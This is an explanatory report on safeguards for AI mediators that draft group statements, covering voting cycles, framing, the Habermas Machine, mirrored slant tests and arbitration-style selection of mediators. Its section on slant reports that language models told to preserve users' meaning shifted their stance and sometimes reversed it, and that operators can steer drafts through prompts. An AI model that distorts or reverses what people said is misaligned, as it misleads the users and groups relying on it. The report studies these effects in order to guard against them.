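# Procedural safeguards on how AI mediators set agendas and frame options

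## What AI mediators do, and how agendas and frames change group decisions

An AI mediator is an AI system that collects a group's views and drafts options, summaries or joint statements, which the group then discusses or votes on. Public bodies have begun to use AI in this way mainly because reading what people write takes so long. Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to work through more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a contested land-use question. According to Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, no municipal government could have handled that volume before. California's Engaged California programme used AI synthesis to consult people on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires.

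*Agora* (2026), a paper on teaching people to find consensus, cites a list of eleven possible uses of AI in a citizens' assembly, from helping to set the agenda to writing the final consensus statement. Most of these uses are attractive because AI can work at a large scale. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a mediator can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, which no human facilitator could do.

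The convenor is the body that sets up a deliberation, pays for it and receives its result. Procedural safeguards are rules that a convenor can adopt to limit how far the mediator steers that result. They cover, for example, who picks the mediator, who writes the list of issues, who checks the drafts and what the public can see afterwards. They are needed because whoever drafts and orders the options can change a group's decision without writing anything false.

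### From opinions to a draft

Suppose a town council asks six residents to each type a short paragraph on whether to lower the voting age to 16. Two are in favour, two are against, and two would accept it for local elections only, perhaps as a trial. All six want better civics lessons. Shortly afterwards, an AI mediator sends them this draft: "Most of us would let 16-year-olds vote in local elections, as a trial, if schools teach more about government." They vote on it, write objections, get a revised draft and vote again.

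Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, use Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine to illustrate how an AI mediator can turn participants' paragraphs into a draft group statement. A language model first writes a batch of candidate statements, for instance 32, that word and combine the opinions differently. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how much that person would agree with each candidate. The system turns these predictions into one ranking per participant and combines the rankings with a voting rule. It then sends the group the winning candidate or a handful of the top ones. After participants send in critiques, the system uses the same process to produce a revision.

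So an election takes place before the residents vote on anything, and its ballots are predictions of what they would say. A convenor could also ask an ordinary chatbot for a summary. There would then be no election, and the group would get whatever the model writes.

This report uses three terms for what an AI mediator controls. The *agenda* is the set of issues and options a group considers, how they are combined, and the order in which the group decides them. The *frame* is the wording and emphasis that make some considerations about an option more prominent than others. *Discretion* covers the choices the mediator can make that neither the rules nor the participants have settled.

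The six residents' paragraphs would support a different draft equally well: "We disagree about lowering the voting age, and we agree that schools should teach more about government." Both drafts are accurate, but only one puts a change to the voting age on the agenda. Neither the rules nor the paragraphs determine which one the residents will read.

### How the order of votes picks the winner

The order in which a group votes on options can decide the outcome, even when nobody's preferences change and everyone votes honestly. This can happen with as few as three people and three options.

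- Ana prefers X to Y, and Y to Z.
- Ben prefers Y to Z, and Z to X.
- Chloe prefers Z to X, and X to Y.

If the three vote on the options in pairs, each vote is decided two to one. X beats Y with votes from Ana and Chloe, Y beats Z with votes from Ana and Ben, and Z beats X with votes from Ben and Chloe. The majority's preferences form a circle, called a voting cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent. Every option loses to another, so any of them can be defeated unless the rules limit which options may challenge it.

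Now suppose the group votes the way many committees do, first between two options and then between the winner and the remaining option.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X | X against Z | Z |
| Y against Z | Y | Y against X | X |
| X against Z | Z | Z against Y | Y |

The option the chair saves for the last vote wins. A chair who knows the three rankings can therefore make any option win by majority vote, and can truthfully report that it beat its final rival two to one.

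The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet described the cycle in a 1785 essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the same rankings, each held by a third of the group, so a two-thirds majority supports each preference in the cycle. The political scientist William Riker studied how politicians win by rearranging choices like these instead of changing anyone's mind, and in the 1980s he coined the word "heresthetic" for it.

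Voters can't easily notice the cycle. In the first row of the table, they learn that X beats Y and that Z beats X, which looks like a ranking with Z at the top. They never vote on Y against Z, which would expose the cycle. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, shows that with *m* options this procedure takes *m* − 1 votes, while there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs to compare. A group with eight options therefore votes seven times and leaves 21 of its 28 pairs untested.

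If the voters know one another's rankings, they can look ahead. In the first row, Ana can see that if X wins the first vote, Z, her last choice, will win in the end. She does better to vote for Y at the start, and then Y wins. Looking ahead changes which order the chair needs, but the chair can still choose the winner, because each of the three orders still produces a different one.

Miller shows that an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote wins in any voting order, provided that people vote honestly. Cycles also seem to be rare in practice, which might suggest that the problem has little practical importance.

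For AI mediators that would be a mistake, because a mediator usually decides which options exist as well as their order. An option that would beat all the others cannot win if it is not on the ballot. In the three-person example, leaving an option out changes the result as effectively as reordering. Without X the group picks Y, without Y it picks Z, and without Z it picks X. Omission is also harder to catch, since voters can see the order in which they voted but may not know that an option was left out.

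### How wording shifts support

Framing can change people's preferences. In an experiment in Quattrone and Tversky's *Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice* (1988), people chose between a policy that would bring 10% unemployment and 12% inflation and one that would bring 5% unemployment and 17% inflation. Of these people, 64% chose the second. Other people read about the same policies with employment rates of 90% and 95% in place of the unemployment rates, and only 46% chose the second. The majority now preferred the first policy, presumably because going from 10 to 5 looks like halving a problem while going from 90 to 95 looks like a small gain.

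Requiring complete descriptions, which give the good and bad sides of every option, only partly reduces framing effects. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* reports an experiment in which 1,697 participants chose between safer and riskier options framed as gains or as losses. Some of the usual framing effect arose because the two versions mentioned different outcomes, but an effect remained among the 477 participants who saw full descriptions.

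AI summaries can also change opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Spiro, 2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on four publicly debated topics, some with an AI summary stressing benefits and some with one stressing harms. Readers' attitudes and support for policies ended up closer to the summary's stance than those of a group that saw no summary. This is less direct evidence of framing effects than the unemployment experiment, because a summary of harms gives readers different information from a summary of benefits. But a mediator's summary also gives readers different information depending on which of 4,000 responses it mentions.

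People are poor judges of this influence on themselves. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 278 people who read AI summaries and user reviews of products. They said they preferred the user reviews, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. Product reviews differ greatly from public policy, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, it would be unwise to rely on participants in a mediation to report that a draft has swayed them.

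### Three sources of influence

A draft can lean to one side because of the model's own tendencies, the convenor's brief or the instructions of the operator (the company or agency that runs the system).

A model can change how something is framed without anyone intending it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries with the original interviews and product reviews. Most of the models changed the framing in between 14.5% and 16% of their summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5%. In the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Those models are now old and the rates may well have dropped, but Weinberg makes a similar complaint about deliberation tools in current use, writing that they smooth over disagreements and tend to lose uncommon views. In Weinberg's example, 200 comments out of 10,000 concern one immigrant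 neighbourhood, and a summary may fold them into a general heading about community impact. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, trace part of the problem to training data, in which minority viewpoints are already scarce.

The operator's influence is deliberate, or at least comes from choices that could have been made differently. The operator writes the prompt, sets the number of candidates and chooses the rule that combines the predicted rankings, which can matter a great deal. Tessler and colleagues describe earlier work that compared a rule weighing everyone's preferences equally with one that considers only the most dissatisfied participant, and they note that a designer could adjust the rule to amplify minority voices. They present this as an advantage because the rule is explicit and open to inspection, though that depends on the operator publishing it. In many public consultations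 the operator is a private vendor, and Weinberg objects that firms with no democratic mandate then decide which voices to surface and how to frame trade-offs.

The convenor's brief sets the question, the background material and the deadline before the mediator receives any opinions. The question "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" invites a yes, a no or a compromise. Asking "How can we get more young people to take part in local politics?" might instead produce a draft about bus fares and evening meetings, with the voting age as one item among several. Even a flawless summary of the answers would reflect the convenor's choice of question.

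Distinguishing between these matters because their remedies differ. Rewording a loaded question won't correct a model that plays down dissent, and the question will still be loaded if only the model is replaced. It is hard to tell from the finished text which is responsible. The words "as a trial" in the residents' draft could come from the model's tendency to produce compromises, a prompt that asks for moderate proposals, or a mention of trials in the council's background notes.

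### Drafts that nobody sees

If a mediator writes 32 candidate drafts and shows only one, the group votes without seeing the other 31 or how that one was selected. Suppose five of the six residents approve the draft about local elections. The council then knows that this draft is acceptable, but not whether all six would have approved the draft about civics lessons, or whether five would also have approved a draft that committed the town to something quite different.

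Publishing the rejected candidates would help with that, but some options never become drafts. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents play lawmakers and a mediator drafts statements for them over five rounds. All the candidates in a round start from the same material and differ only because the model's sampling is random, so ten drafts may be ten wordings of one idea. The statement that the agents select becomes part of the material for the next round, so an omission at the start can persist to the end.

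The agents in that simulation also have no direct contact with one another and learn about the others only through the mediator's text. People who type their opinions into a website and get a draft back are in much the same position. If a summary leaves out a point that three residents made, residents meeting in person may notice that the others made it too, but online each is likely to assume that nobody else agreed. Organizers are not much better off when there are thousands of responses, since they would have to read the responses themselves to check the summary, and they bought the system to avoid that work.

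### What a safeguard has to show

Any safeguard against this needs an answer to two questions: what does it prevent, and what speed or coherence does it give up?

A safeguard should specify which kind of influence it is meant to prevent, because a general claim of "fairness" is easy to make but hard to test. For example, fixing the order of votes in advance stops a chair from choosing the order after seeing the preferences, but it doesn't affect how the options are worded.

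Speed is the main advantage that AI mediation could lose to safeguards. Tessler and colleagues report that their system produces a statement in seconds, where human mediators needed several minutes, and having a person check every draft uses up some of the time saved. But Enríquez and colleagues argue that deliberation is slow by nature, because people need time to understand other views and revise their own, and that AI should make information easier to get but leave the thinking to people. On that view, a pause for participants to read a draft properly does little harm, while a week's wait for a vendor to release a file has no benefit.

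Coherence means that the parts of a text, or a group's decisions, are consistent with one another. If each of the six residents can insert a sentence into the joint statement, every view is included, but the statement may contradict itself. A town that votes separately on a new bus line and a tax cut may adopt both and be unable to pay for the buses. A single drafter can avoid such results more easily, which is an argument for leaving the mediator some discretion.

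Some discretion will always remain, because someone has to turn 4,000 responses into a list short enough to vote on, and any such list leaves things out and puts something first. Drawing the order by lot stops anyone from choosing it, but in a voting cycle the lot then determines the winner, and somebody still has to write the options. Enríquez and colleagues propose that AI in a deliberation should never limit people's available actions without their knowledge. A mediator that shows one draft out of 32 always limits them, so a convenor can realistically secure only the second half of that principle, by ensuring that participants know a selection took place, who or what made it, and how to object.

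## Listing the mediator's choices and testing it for bias

Before a convenor can tell participants that a selection took place, the convenor has to find out where selections happen. This requires listing every choice in the process and noting who or what makes it. The list takes little work if the operator cooperates, and it can reveal choices that nobody had recognized as choices, such as how many drafts to generate.

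The Habermas Machine is a good system to practice on because its designers have described it in detail. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It ran on versions of Chinchilla, a language model that is now small and dated, so its scores are out of date. But any mediator that drafts statements for a group has to make most of the same choices.

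### Who decides what in the Habermas Machine

Participants had no part in choosing the questions they discussed. A language model wrote candidate questions from a small set of examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, leaving about 5,500. Groups, usually of five, discussed three questions in about an hour without meeting. Each person typed an opinion in private, in 65 words on average, and interacted only with the machine.

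The machine then produced its drafts and predicted how everyone would rank them. *Habermas Machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports 16 drafts per round. The generative model, which wrote the drafts, had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the reward model, which predicted the rankings, had 1.4 billion.

The system combined the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft wins. If the majorities form a voting cycle, larger majorities override smaller ones. If the model writes one compromise in ten slightly different wordings, the method keeps them from splitting the vote and letting a different draft win.

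Participants ranked the drafts that passed this filter, and the same rule determined a winner from their real rankings. They then wrote critiques, ranked the revised drafts, and chose between the winners of the two rounds.

| Step | Who or what decides | What is left open |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | The organisers, with a language model | Which issues come up, and in what words |
| Writing opinions | The participants | What to argue, within a time and word limit |
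| Drafting statements | The generative model | Which points to include, combine or drop |
| Predicting rankings | The reward model | How much each person would like each draft |
| Combining rankings | The operator, who picks the rule in advance | How much each preference counts |
| Ranking the drafts on show | The participants | Which of the surviving drafts they prefer |
| Writing critiques | The participants | What to object to |
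| Revising | Both models, then the participants' rankings | Which objections change the text |
| Final vote | The participants | The first winner or the revised one |

Participants make the final decision, but only on texts that both models have already filtered. A participant's point reaches the others only if the generative model includes it in a draft and the reward model predicts that people will like that draft.

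In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system did nothing to ensure a varied batch of drafts beyond stopping the model from submitting exactly the same draft twice. The Schulze method can't make up for this, because it protects the vote from near-copies but doesn't add different ideas to the ballot. The researchers would like the batch as a whole to reflect the spread of opinion in the group, even if individual drafts lean one way or the other. Text embeddings, which turn a passage into a list of numbers so that software can compare meanings, could measure how well a batch reflects that spread. They add that the measure is imperfect, because a good compromise may not resemble any of the opinions that went into it.

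The reward model probably deserves the closest scrutiny. When the researchers tested which components of the system mattered, the simulated election, which uses the reward model's predictions, contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. Those predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or belong to groups that are scarce in the training data. Over-65s were underrepresented among the 2,110 people whose answers trained the system. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them, and a convenor could ask a vendor for this feature.

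The list of choices gets longer as groups grow. For 1,000 residents, the 2026 paper proposes 100 virtual tables of ten people, each with its own statement. The machine would then look for agreement among the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting statements. Residents could inspect the intermediate statements, which is better than having one opaque summary of 1,000 opinions. But the process would produce 111 statements, each with its own drafts and predictions, and somebody would have to decide who sits at which table.

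### How it performed

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for each statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words to 105, and people tended to like longer statements, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

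That is a modest win over amateurs. Professional facilitators might have done better, and the human mediators had no critique round to help them improve their drafts. A panel of 155 outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly.

Critiques improved the text. In the three main cohorts, people preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have favoured it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare revisions that used the critiques with drafts written without them. The groups ranked the revisions higher.

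People's opinions also moved closer together. The share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort. Among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, agreement didn't change. The machine may not fully explain the convergence, though, because an exploratory analysis found a similar effect when a human mediator's statement won.

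Convergence is welcome only if the mediator isn't steering people towards it. The researchers had reason to check, because in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, separate groups tended to move the same way on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Using text embeddings, the researchers measured how often each group's statements leaned more towards "agree" than the group's own opinions did. Groups where this happened more often weren't significantly more likely to shift towards "agree".

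This is partly reassuring. The estimated effect was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, which is consistent with a moderate influence. More importantly, the test relies on differences between groups, so it would have had little to detect if the machine had tilted every group's statements by the same amount.

### What the critics object to

The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded to the 2024 paper with a letter in *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Research's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suspect that participants trusted the machine because it seemed objective, and that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. Matt Pearce's essay *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes their point that different voting rules can produce very different decisions from the same inputs.

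The choice of voting rule can change which draft wins, even with only five people. Suppose three residents rank three drafts A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Under the Schulze method, A wins because it beats each rival three to two. If a first place instead earns two points and a second place one, B wins by seven points to six. A is the first choice of three residents but the last choice of two, while nobody ranks B last. Both rules are respectable and treat everyone equally, but participants who see only the winner can't tell that the other rule would have given them a different text.

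Giving every participant equal weight is itself a choice. In *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, an online response to the 2024 paper, Spang and Coeckelbergh argue that a mediator should consider who has more to lose. In a decision about closing a street to cars, for instance, equal weights give a shopkeeper on that street no more say than someone across town.

In CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra worries that people will examine a machine's text less critically if they take it to be neutral. Tessler and colleagues (2026) have the opposite worry, that people will distrust an algorithm even when it does better than a human. They propose explaining how the system works and letting participants correct how it represents their views. This seems sensible for both problems, but they don't report an experiment testing whether it changes how much people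 trust the result.

Other critics object to the goal. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design makes agreement necessary, because a session can't end by finding that people's positions are irreconcilable. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, make a similar case. Jürgen Habermas, after whom the machine is named, seems to object too. A blog post, *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), reports that he told a German newspaper that the researchers had misunderstood his theory.

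The designers had partly anticipated this. Their 2024 paper points out that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. The 2026 paper adds that "common ground" can mean points that people accept for the sake of the discussion, and that a useful statement might report that the group agrees on X and disagrees on Y. People can also reject the drafts.

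These replies show that the machine can write a frank account of a split, but it is less clear that such an account would win. The reward model ranks drafts by predicted endorsement, so a frank draft has to compete with vaguer ones that offend nobody. Tessler and colleagues warn that in large groups, optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements. The last vote also offered only two statements, with no option to reject both, although participants could rate both poorly. A convenor can easily fix that by adding "no joint statement" to the ballot.

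Palomo Hernández also criticises how the questions were produced. One example question that the designers gave the language model was whether it would be good to "further increase" taxes on corporations, which may suggest that they have already gone up a lot. He accepts that the machine could just as well work on questions from participants. His criticism that the machine's notion of fairness is utilitarian applies mainly to a 2022 predecessor, which maximised average predicted agreement. The 2024 version uses a ranked vote.

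### Slant in models told to preserve meaning

Slant is a consistent shift in a mediator's output towards one side, relative to what participants put in. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured slant in the editing of single texts, a simpler task than mediation. They took people's arguments and tweets on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They had nine language models from five families turn the arguments into social media posts or improve the tweets, with instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning. Software scored every text before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

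The models shifted the posts anyway, mostly in similar directions across model families. Google's Gemma 3 12B pushed tweets towards support on every topic except atheism, where it pushed the other way. Some edits reversed the meaning. One tweet mocked alarm about cracking summer ice and called climate change a hoax, but the "improved" version cited new research on thinning Arctic ice and urged climate action.

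Such reversals were common on some topics. Gemma turned 61% of the tweets against feminism into posts that the software classified as supportive, and fewer than 1% of the supportive tweets into opposing ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model from OpenAI, reversed 19% of the opposing tweets and fewer than 1% of the supportive ones. The main analysis leaves reversals out on the grounds that users wouldn't publish a post that contradicts their views, so it probably understates the shift.

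Asking a model for its opinion is a poor substitute for this kind of test. Across models and topics, the views the models stated when asked directly correlated only moderately with the slant of their edits (0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match). For example, the models spoke favourably of atheism when asked, but tended to slant posts against it when editing them.

No human readers checked the experiment's scores. The software correctly classified about 87% of the original tweets, but only 82% of those on feminism, its worst topic, so some apparent reversals may be scoring errors. One of the three prompts for improving tweets asked for a "more engaging" post, which may have encouraged exaggeration. Old, sarcastic tweets are also harder to edit faithfully than a paragraph from a resident who is trying to be clear. A convenor therefore shouldn't expect a mediator to introduce the same amount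 of slant, but also shouldn't assume that an instruction to preserve meaning will prevent it.

When Tsirtsis and colleagues put statements of ideology before Gemma's instructions, the model's slant moved in the expected direction. Sufficiently conservative wording weakened and even reversed its slant in favour of abortion. Operators can therefore use prompts to correct a slant, or dishonestly to create one. The researchers also traced a slant in a deployed feature on X to one line of the prompt.

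### How a small slant can grow

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when people keep reading one another's edited posts. Each person in the model has an original opinion between 0 and 1 and a degree of stubbornness, λ. At every step,

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of the neighbours' posts.

The AI edits the posts before anyone reads them. In the simplest version, the edit turns an opinion *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, where *ν* is the position the AI treats as neutral and *m* is the share of the original opinion that the edit keeps. The AI then works like an extra neighbour that everyone has in common, whose opinion is always *ν*.

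If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion equals the shift from a single round of edits multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

With *m* = 0.7 and λ = 0.1, the multiplier is about 2.4, so edits that first move the average opinion by 0.05 would eventually move it by 0.12. If people are more stubborn (λ = 0.5), the multiplier is about 0.8, so the network reduces the initial shift.

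The researchers then ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, with artificial opinions and edits modelled on Gemma's. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off effect after 100 rounds of mutual influence, the highest figure across the settings they tried. These conditions are very different from those of a group of five that sees one draft and one revision. The risk is greater in a consultation that runs for months and feeds each round's summary into the next.

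### A mirrored test

A convenor can measure a mediator's slant before a process starts by giving it two mirror-image sets of opinions. On the voting age, for example, each paragraph in the first set would have a partner in the second that takes the opposite side with similar length, confidence and quality. If a mediator without slant moves the draft for one set a little towards opposition, it should move the draft for the other equally far towards support.

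Suppose the first set averages 0.60 on the scale from against to in favour, and the second averages 0.40. The mediator's drafts score 0.62 and 0.48.

| | Mostly in favour | Mostly against |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the opinions | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Score of the draft | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Shift | +0.02 | +0.08 |

The slant is the average of the two shifts, +0.05. Subtracting it gives draft scores of 0.57 and 0.43, each 0.07 from the midpoint. The opinions were 0.10 from the midpoint, so the mediator has also pulled both sets 30% of the way to the middle.

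A pull to the middle and a slant call for different responses. A system that looks for compromise can be expected to pull towards the middle, and this treats both sides alike. A convenor may accept a 30% pull, or may find that it weakens a clear majority's view. Slant favours one side whatever the group thinks, and a mediator should not add it.

Testing with only one set would have been misleading. The first set moved by just 0.02, which looks harmless, but only because the pull to the middle offset most of the slant. The editing formula from the network model fits these numbers with *m* = 0.7 and a neutral point of about 0.67. With those values, a group that averages 0.80 would get a draft at 0.76, and a convenor who tested only that group might conclude that the mediator leans against the proposal.

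The test needs several drafts from each set because a language model writes something different every time. Suppose the scores of drafts from identical opinions have a standard deviation of 0.10. With 16 drafts from each set, the standard error of the slant is about 0.018, so a slant of 0.05 would be detectable. The same 32 drafts give a less precise estimate of the pull, which could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 65%. Sets that average 0.90 and 0.10 would narrow this to about nine percentage points either way. Using several pairs of sets also shows whether the pull is equally strong for moderate and extreme groups, which the simple formula assumes.

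Generating the drafts takes minutes. Most of the effort goes into writing opinions that mirror each other, and people from both sides should check these because a language model used to write them may slant them. People should also check the software's scoring by rating a sample of the texts without knowing which set each came from, because the software may score polished prose as more supportive than plain prose and so report a slant that isn't there.

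It helps to score the whole batch of drafts as well as the winner. If the drafts are balanced but the winners are slanted, the likely cause is the reward model or the voting rule, and a new drafting prompt probably won't help. The convenor should decide how much slant is acceptable before seeing any results, and should repeat the test whenever the operator changes the model or the prompt.

### What the test misses

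The mirrored test scores every text on a single scale from against to in favour, so it can't detect an omitted option. The draft about a trial in local elections and a draft about lowering the voting age for school boards might both score 0.60, so the score would stay the same if the mediator never wrote the second one. A mediator that drops the boldest proposals on both sides will look perfectly fair, because its omissions are symmetrical.

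Averages hide other problems too. A group of six lukewarm supporters and a group split between enthusiasts and opponents can both average 0.60, and a mediator may handle the first group well and the second badly. It may also serve fluent writers better than others, which won't affect the score if each side has the same share of fluent writers. The test starts from a question somebody has already written, so it can't reveal which issues never came up.

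The convenor can detect some omissions by planting an unusual proposal, such as a lower voting age for school board elections only, in two of the six paragraphs in each set and counting how many drafts mention it. Suppose it appears in 14 of 16 drafts when supporters of a lower voting age suggest it, but in 5 of 16 when opponents suggest it as a concession. The mediator is then treating the same idea differently depending on who suggests it, even if its average scores look balanced.

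## Choosing the mediator by ranking, strikes and vetoes

A convenor who has tested several mediators may choose the one whose slant favours the result the convenor wants. Giving participants a say in the choice limits that influence. They can reject a mediator whose slant would hurt them, although this doesn't correct any mediator's slant.

Arbitration is the most developed precedent. The parties to a dispute agree to let a private individual decide it instead of a court, and they help choose that individual. In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014) note that parties often name their role in this choice as one of arbitration's main attractions.

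### Strike-and-rank lists

Under the American Arbitration Association's *Commercial Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* (2022), parties who haven't agreed on an arbitrator each receive the same list of ten names. They have 14 days to strike the names they object to and number the rest in order of preference. They don't have to show each other their lists. The association then invites an arbitrator whom both parties accepted, following their combined preferences. It assumes that a party who misses the deadline accepts all ten.

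The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, uses a similar system for disputes between those firms and their customers. A computer draws ten names at random, leaving out anyone with a known conflict of interest. FINRA's rule *12402. Cases with One Arbitrator* lets each party strike up to four names, so at least two remain when there are two parties. FINRA adds up the parties' rankings of the remaining names and appoints the highest-ranked arbitrator who is available.

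A party can strike a proposed arbitrator without giving a reason. Removing an arbitrator later is much harder, because the party has to point to a definite bias or interest. Removing an AI mediator would also be harder than striking it, since a resident may distrust its drafts without being able to prove they are slanted.

The random draw matters too, because whoever writes the list controls what the parties can choose. FINRA (2026) has about 8,100 arbitrators to draw from, but its draw for three-person panels used to favour some of them. According to FINRA's *Arbitrator List Selection Process* (2025), public arbitrators qualified to chair a panel had two chances to appear on a list and the others had one, until a rule change in January 2026. A convenor with only half a dozen AI mediators can't rely on chance to produce a fair list.

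### Two sides and five mediators

Suppose supporters and opponents of lowering the voting age each send a representative to choose among five mediators. The supporters rank the mediators A, B, C, D, E, and the opponents rank them E, D, C, B, A. The representatives toss a coin to decide who goes first and then take turns striking names, as the parties do in some arbitrations.

1. The supporters strike E.
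2. The opponents strike A.
3. The supporters strike D.
4. The opponents strike B.

That leaves C, and the result would be the same if the opponents went first. Neither side can force a better result, because the other can always strike the two mediators it likes least.

But C is only the middle of this particular list. Suppose each side wants a mediator that leans its way, and a mirrored test has measured each mediator's slant, with positive numbers meaning a slant towards lowering the voting age.

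| The list | Slants of A, B, C, D, E | Slant of the mediator left |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | +0.08, +0.04, 0, −0.04, −0.08 | 0 |
| All lean towards support | +0.09, +0.07, +0.05, +0.03, +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Same model and instructions | +0.05 for all five | +0.05 |

With the second list, the opponents get a mediator that leans against them even when they use their strikes as well as they can. With the third, striking makes no difference because all five mediators produce the same drafts, even if their names and vendors differ.

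The convenor should therefore state which model, version and instructions each mediator uses. Listing five different models may not balance the list, since models from different families often slant the same way. It would be better for the convenor to test the mediators before sending out the list, and to replace some or adjust their prompts until the slants balance. Participants could also nominate mediators, much as parties in arbitration can agree on someone who isn't on the list.

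### Strategic strikes

Opposing sides usually agree on some things. For example, supporters might rank five mediators A, B, C, D, E, while opponents rank them B, A, C, D, E. In the procedure De Clippel and colleagues call *veto-rank*, each side strikes two names in secret and ranks the other three, and the mediator with the best combined ranking wins.

If both sides are honest, they strike D and E, and A and B tie. The supporters can do better by striking B instead of D, because A then wins. The opponents can try the same by striking A. If both do this, C wins, although both sides prefer A and B.

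De Clippel and colleagues proved that no procedure in which both sides choose at the same time can always avoid such results if the sides act strategically and know each other's preferences. They proposed *shortlisting* instead, in which one side picks three of the five names and the other chooses one of them. Here the supporters would shortlist A, D and E, and the opponents would choose A. Going first is an advantage in this case, so a coin toss should decide who does.

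The researchers tested both procedures on 158 students, who each played 40 rounds and earned between nothing and a dollar a round, depending on which option won. Under veto-rank, between 26% and 50% of players were honest, depending on the preferences they were assigned. The table shows how often the result was poor, meaning that both players preferred another option or one player got something below the middle of their ranking.

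| The two players' preferences | Poor results, veto-rank | Poor results, shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly opposite | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed on the top two only | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed on the top three, with the same second choice | 12% | 11% |
| Mixed, with one player's favourite the other's last choice | 21% | 10% |

Shortlisting did better overall, but pairs earned only 2% to 3% more with it, excluding the zero-sum case in the first row. It had no advantage when players had opposite preferences late in a session, after practising with other preferences (13% of results were poor, against 11% under veto-rank).

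Shortlisting also provoked retaliation. In the third row, the player who went first could leave the compromise off the shortlist and offer their own favourite alongside two options that both players disliked. Some opponents then chose one of the bad options, even though this left them worse off.

Residents choosing a mediator probably know less about each other's preferences than these students did, which makes strategic strikes harder to plan, though experienced campaigners might manage it. De Clippel and colleagues also studied labour disputes in New Jersey and found 249 cases in which an employer ranked the same two arbitrators twice and neither served in between. The employer reversed the order in about a third of these cases, which may be a sign of strategy.

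### Choosing as a group

Arbitration is a weaker guide to choosing a mediator for a group. When there are several claimants or respondents, the American Arbitration Association may appoint all the arbitrators. FINRA gives a full set of strikes to every party with its own lawyer, so two separately represented claimants and one respondent have 12 strikes between them for a list of ten. A hundred residents with four strikes each could easily strike every candidate.

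One alternative is approval voting, in which everyone marks all the mediators they would accept and the one with the most marks wins. Suppose 60 of 100 residents support a lower voting age and 40 oppose it, and they choose from the balanced list. If the supporters mark A, B and C and the opponents mark C, D and E, C wins with 100 marks. But if the supporters mark only A and B, those two get 60 marks each and C gets 40. The majority then gets a mediator that leans toward its side.

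A group veto can protect the minority. The convenor removes any mediator that a set number of residents object to, and the group then votes on the rest. How well this protects the minority depends on that number and on how many objections each resident may make.

| Objections per resident | Objections needed to remove a mediator | Mediators that 40 opponents can remove | Can the list run out? |
|---|---|---|---|
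| Unlimited | 34 | All five | Yes, and the opponents can do it alone |
| Two | 34 | Two | Only if objections from both sides cover all five |
| Two | 41 | None | No |
| One | 25 | One | No |

The first rule lets 40 people who want to keep the voting age at 18 block the whole process without persuading anyone. The third can never empty the list, because five removals would take 205 objections and the residents have 200, but it gives the opponents no protection. The second seems the best compromise for this group. The opponents can remove A and B, and the supporters can remove D and E, which leaves C. The supporters have enough objections to remove C as well, but whether they would want to depends on what happens when the list is empty.

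### When no mediator is left

The default rule determines who gains from a deadlock. If the convenor cancels the process, people who want no change have a reason to object to every candidate. If the convenor instead picks the mediator itself, it has a reason to offer a list nobody likes.

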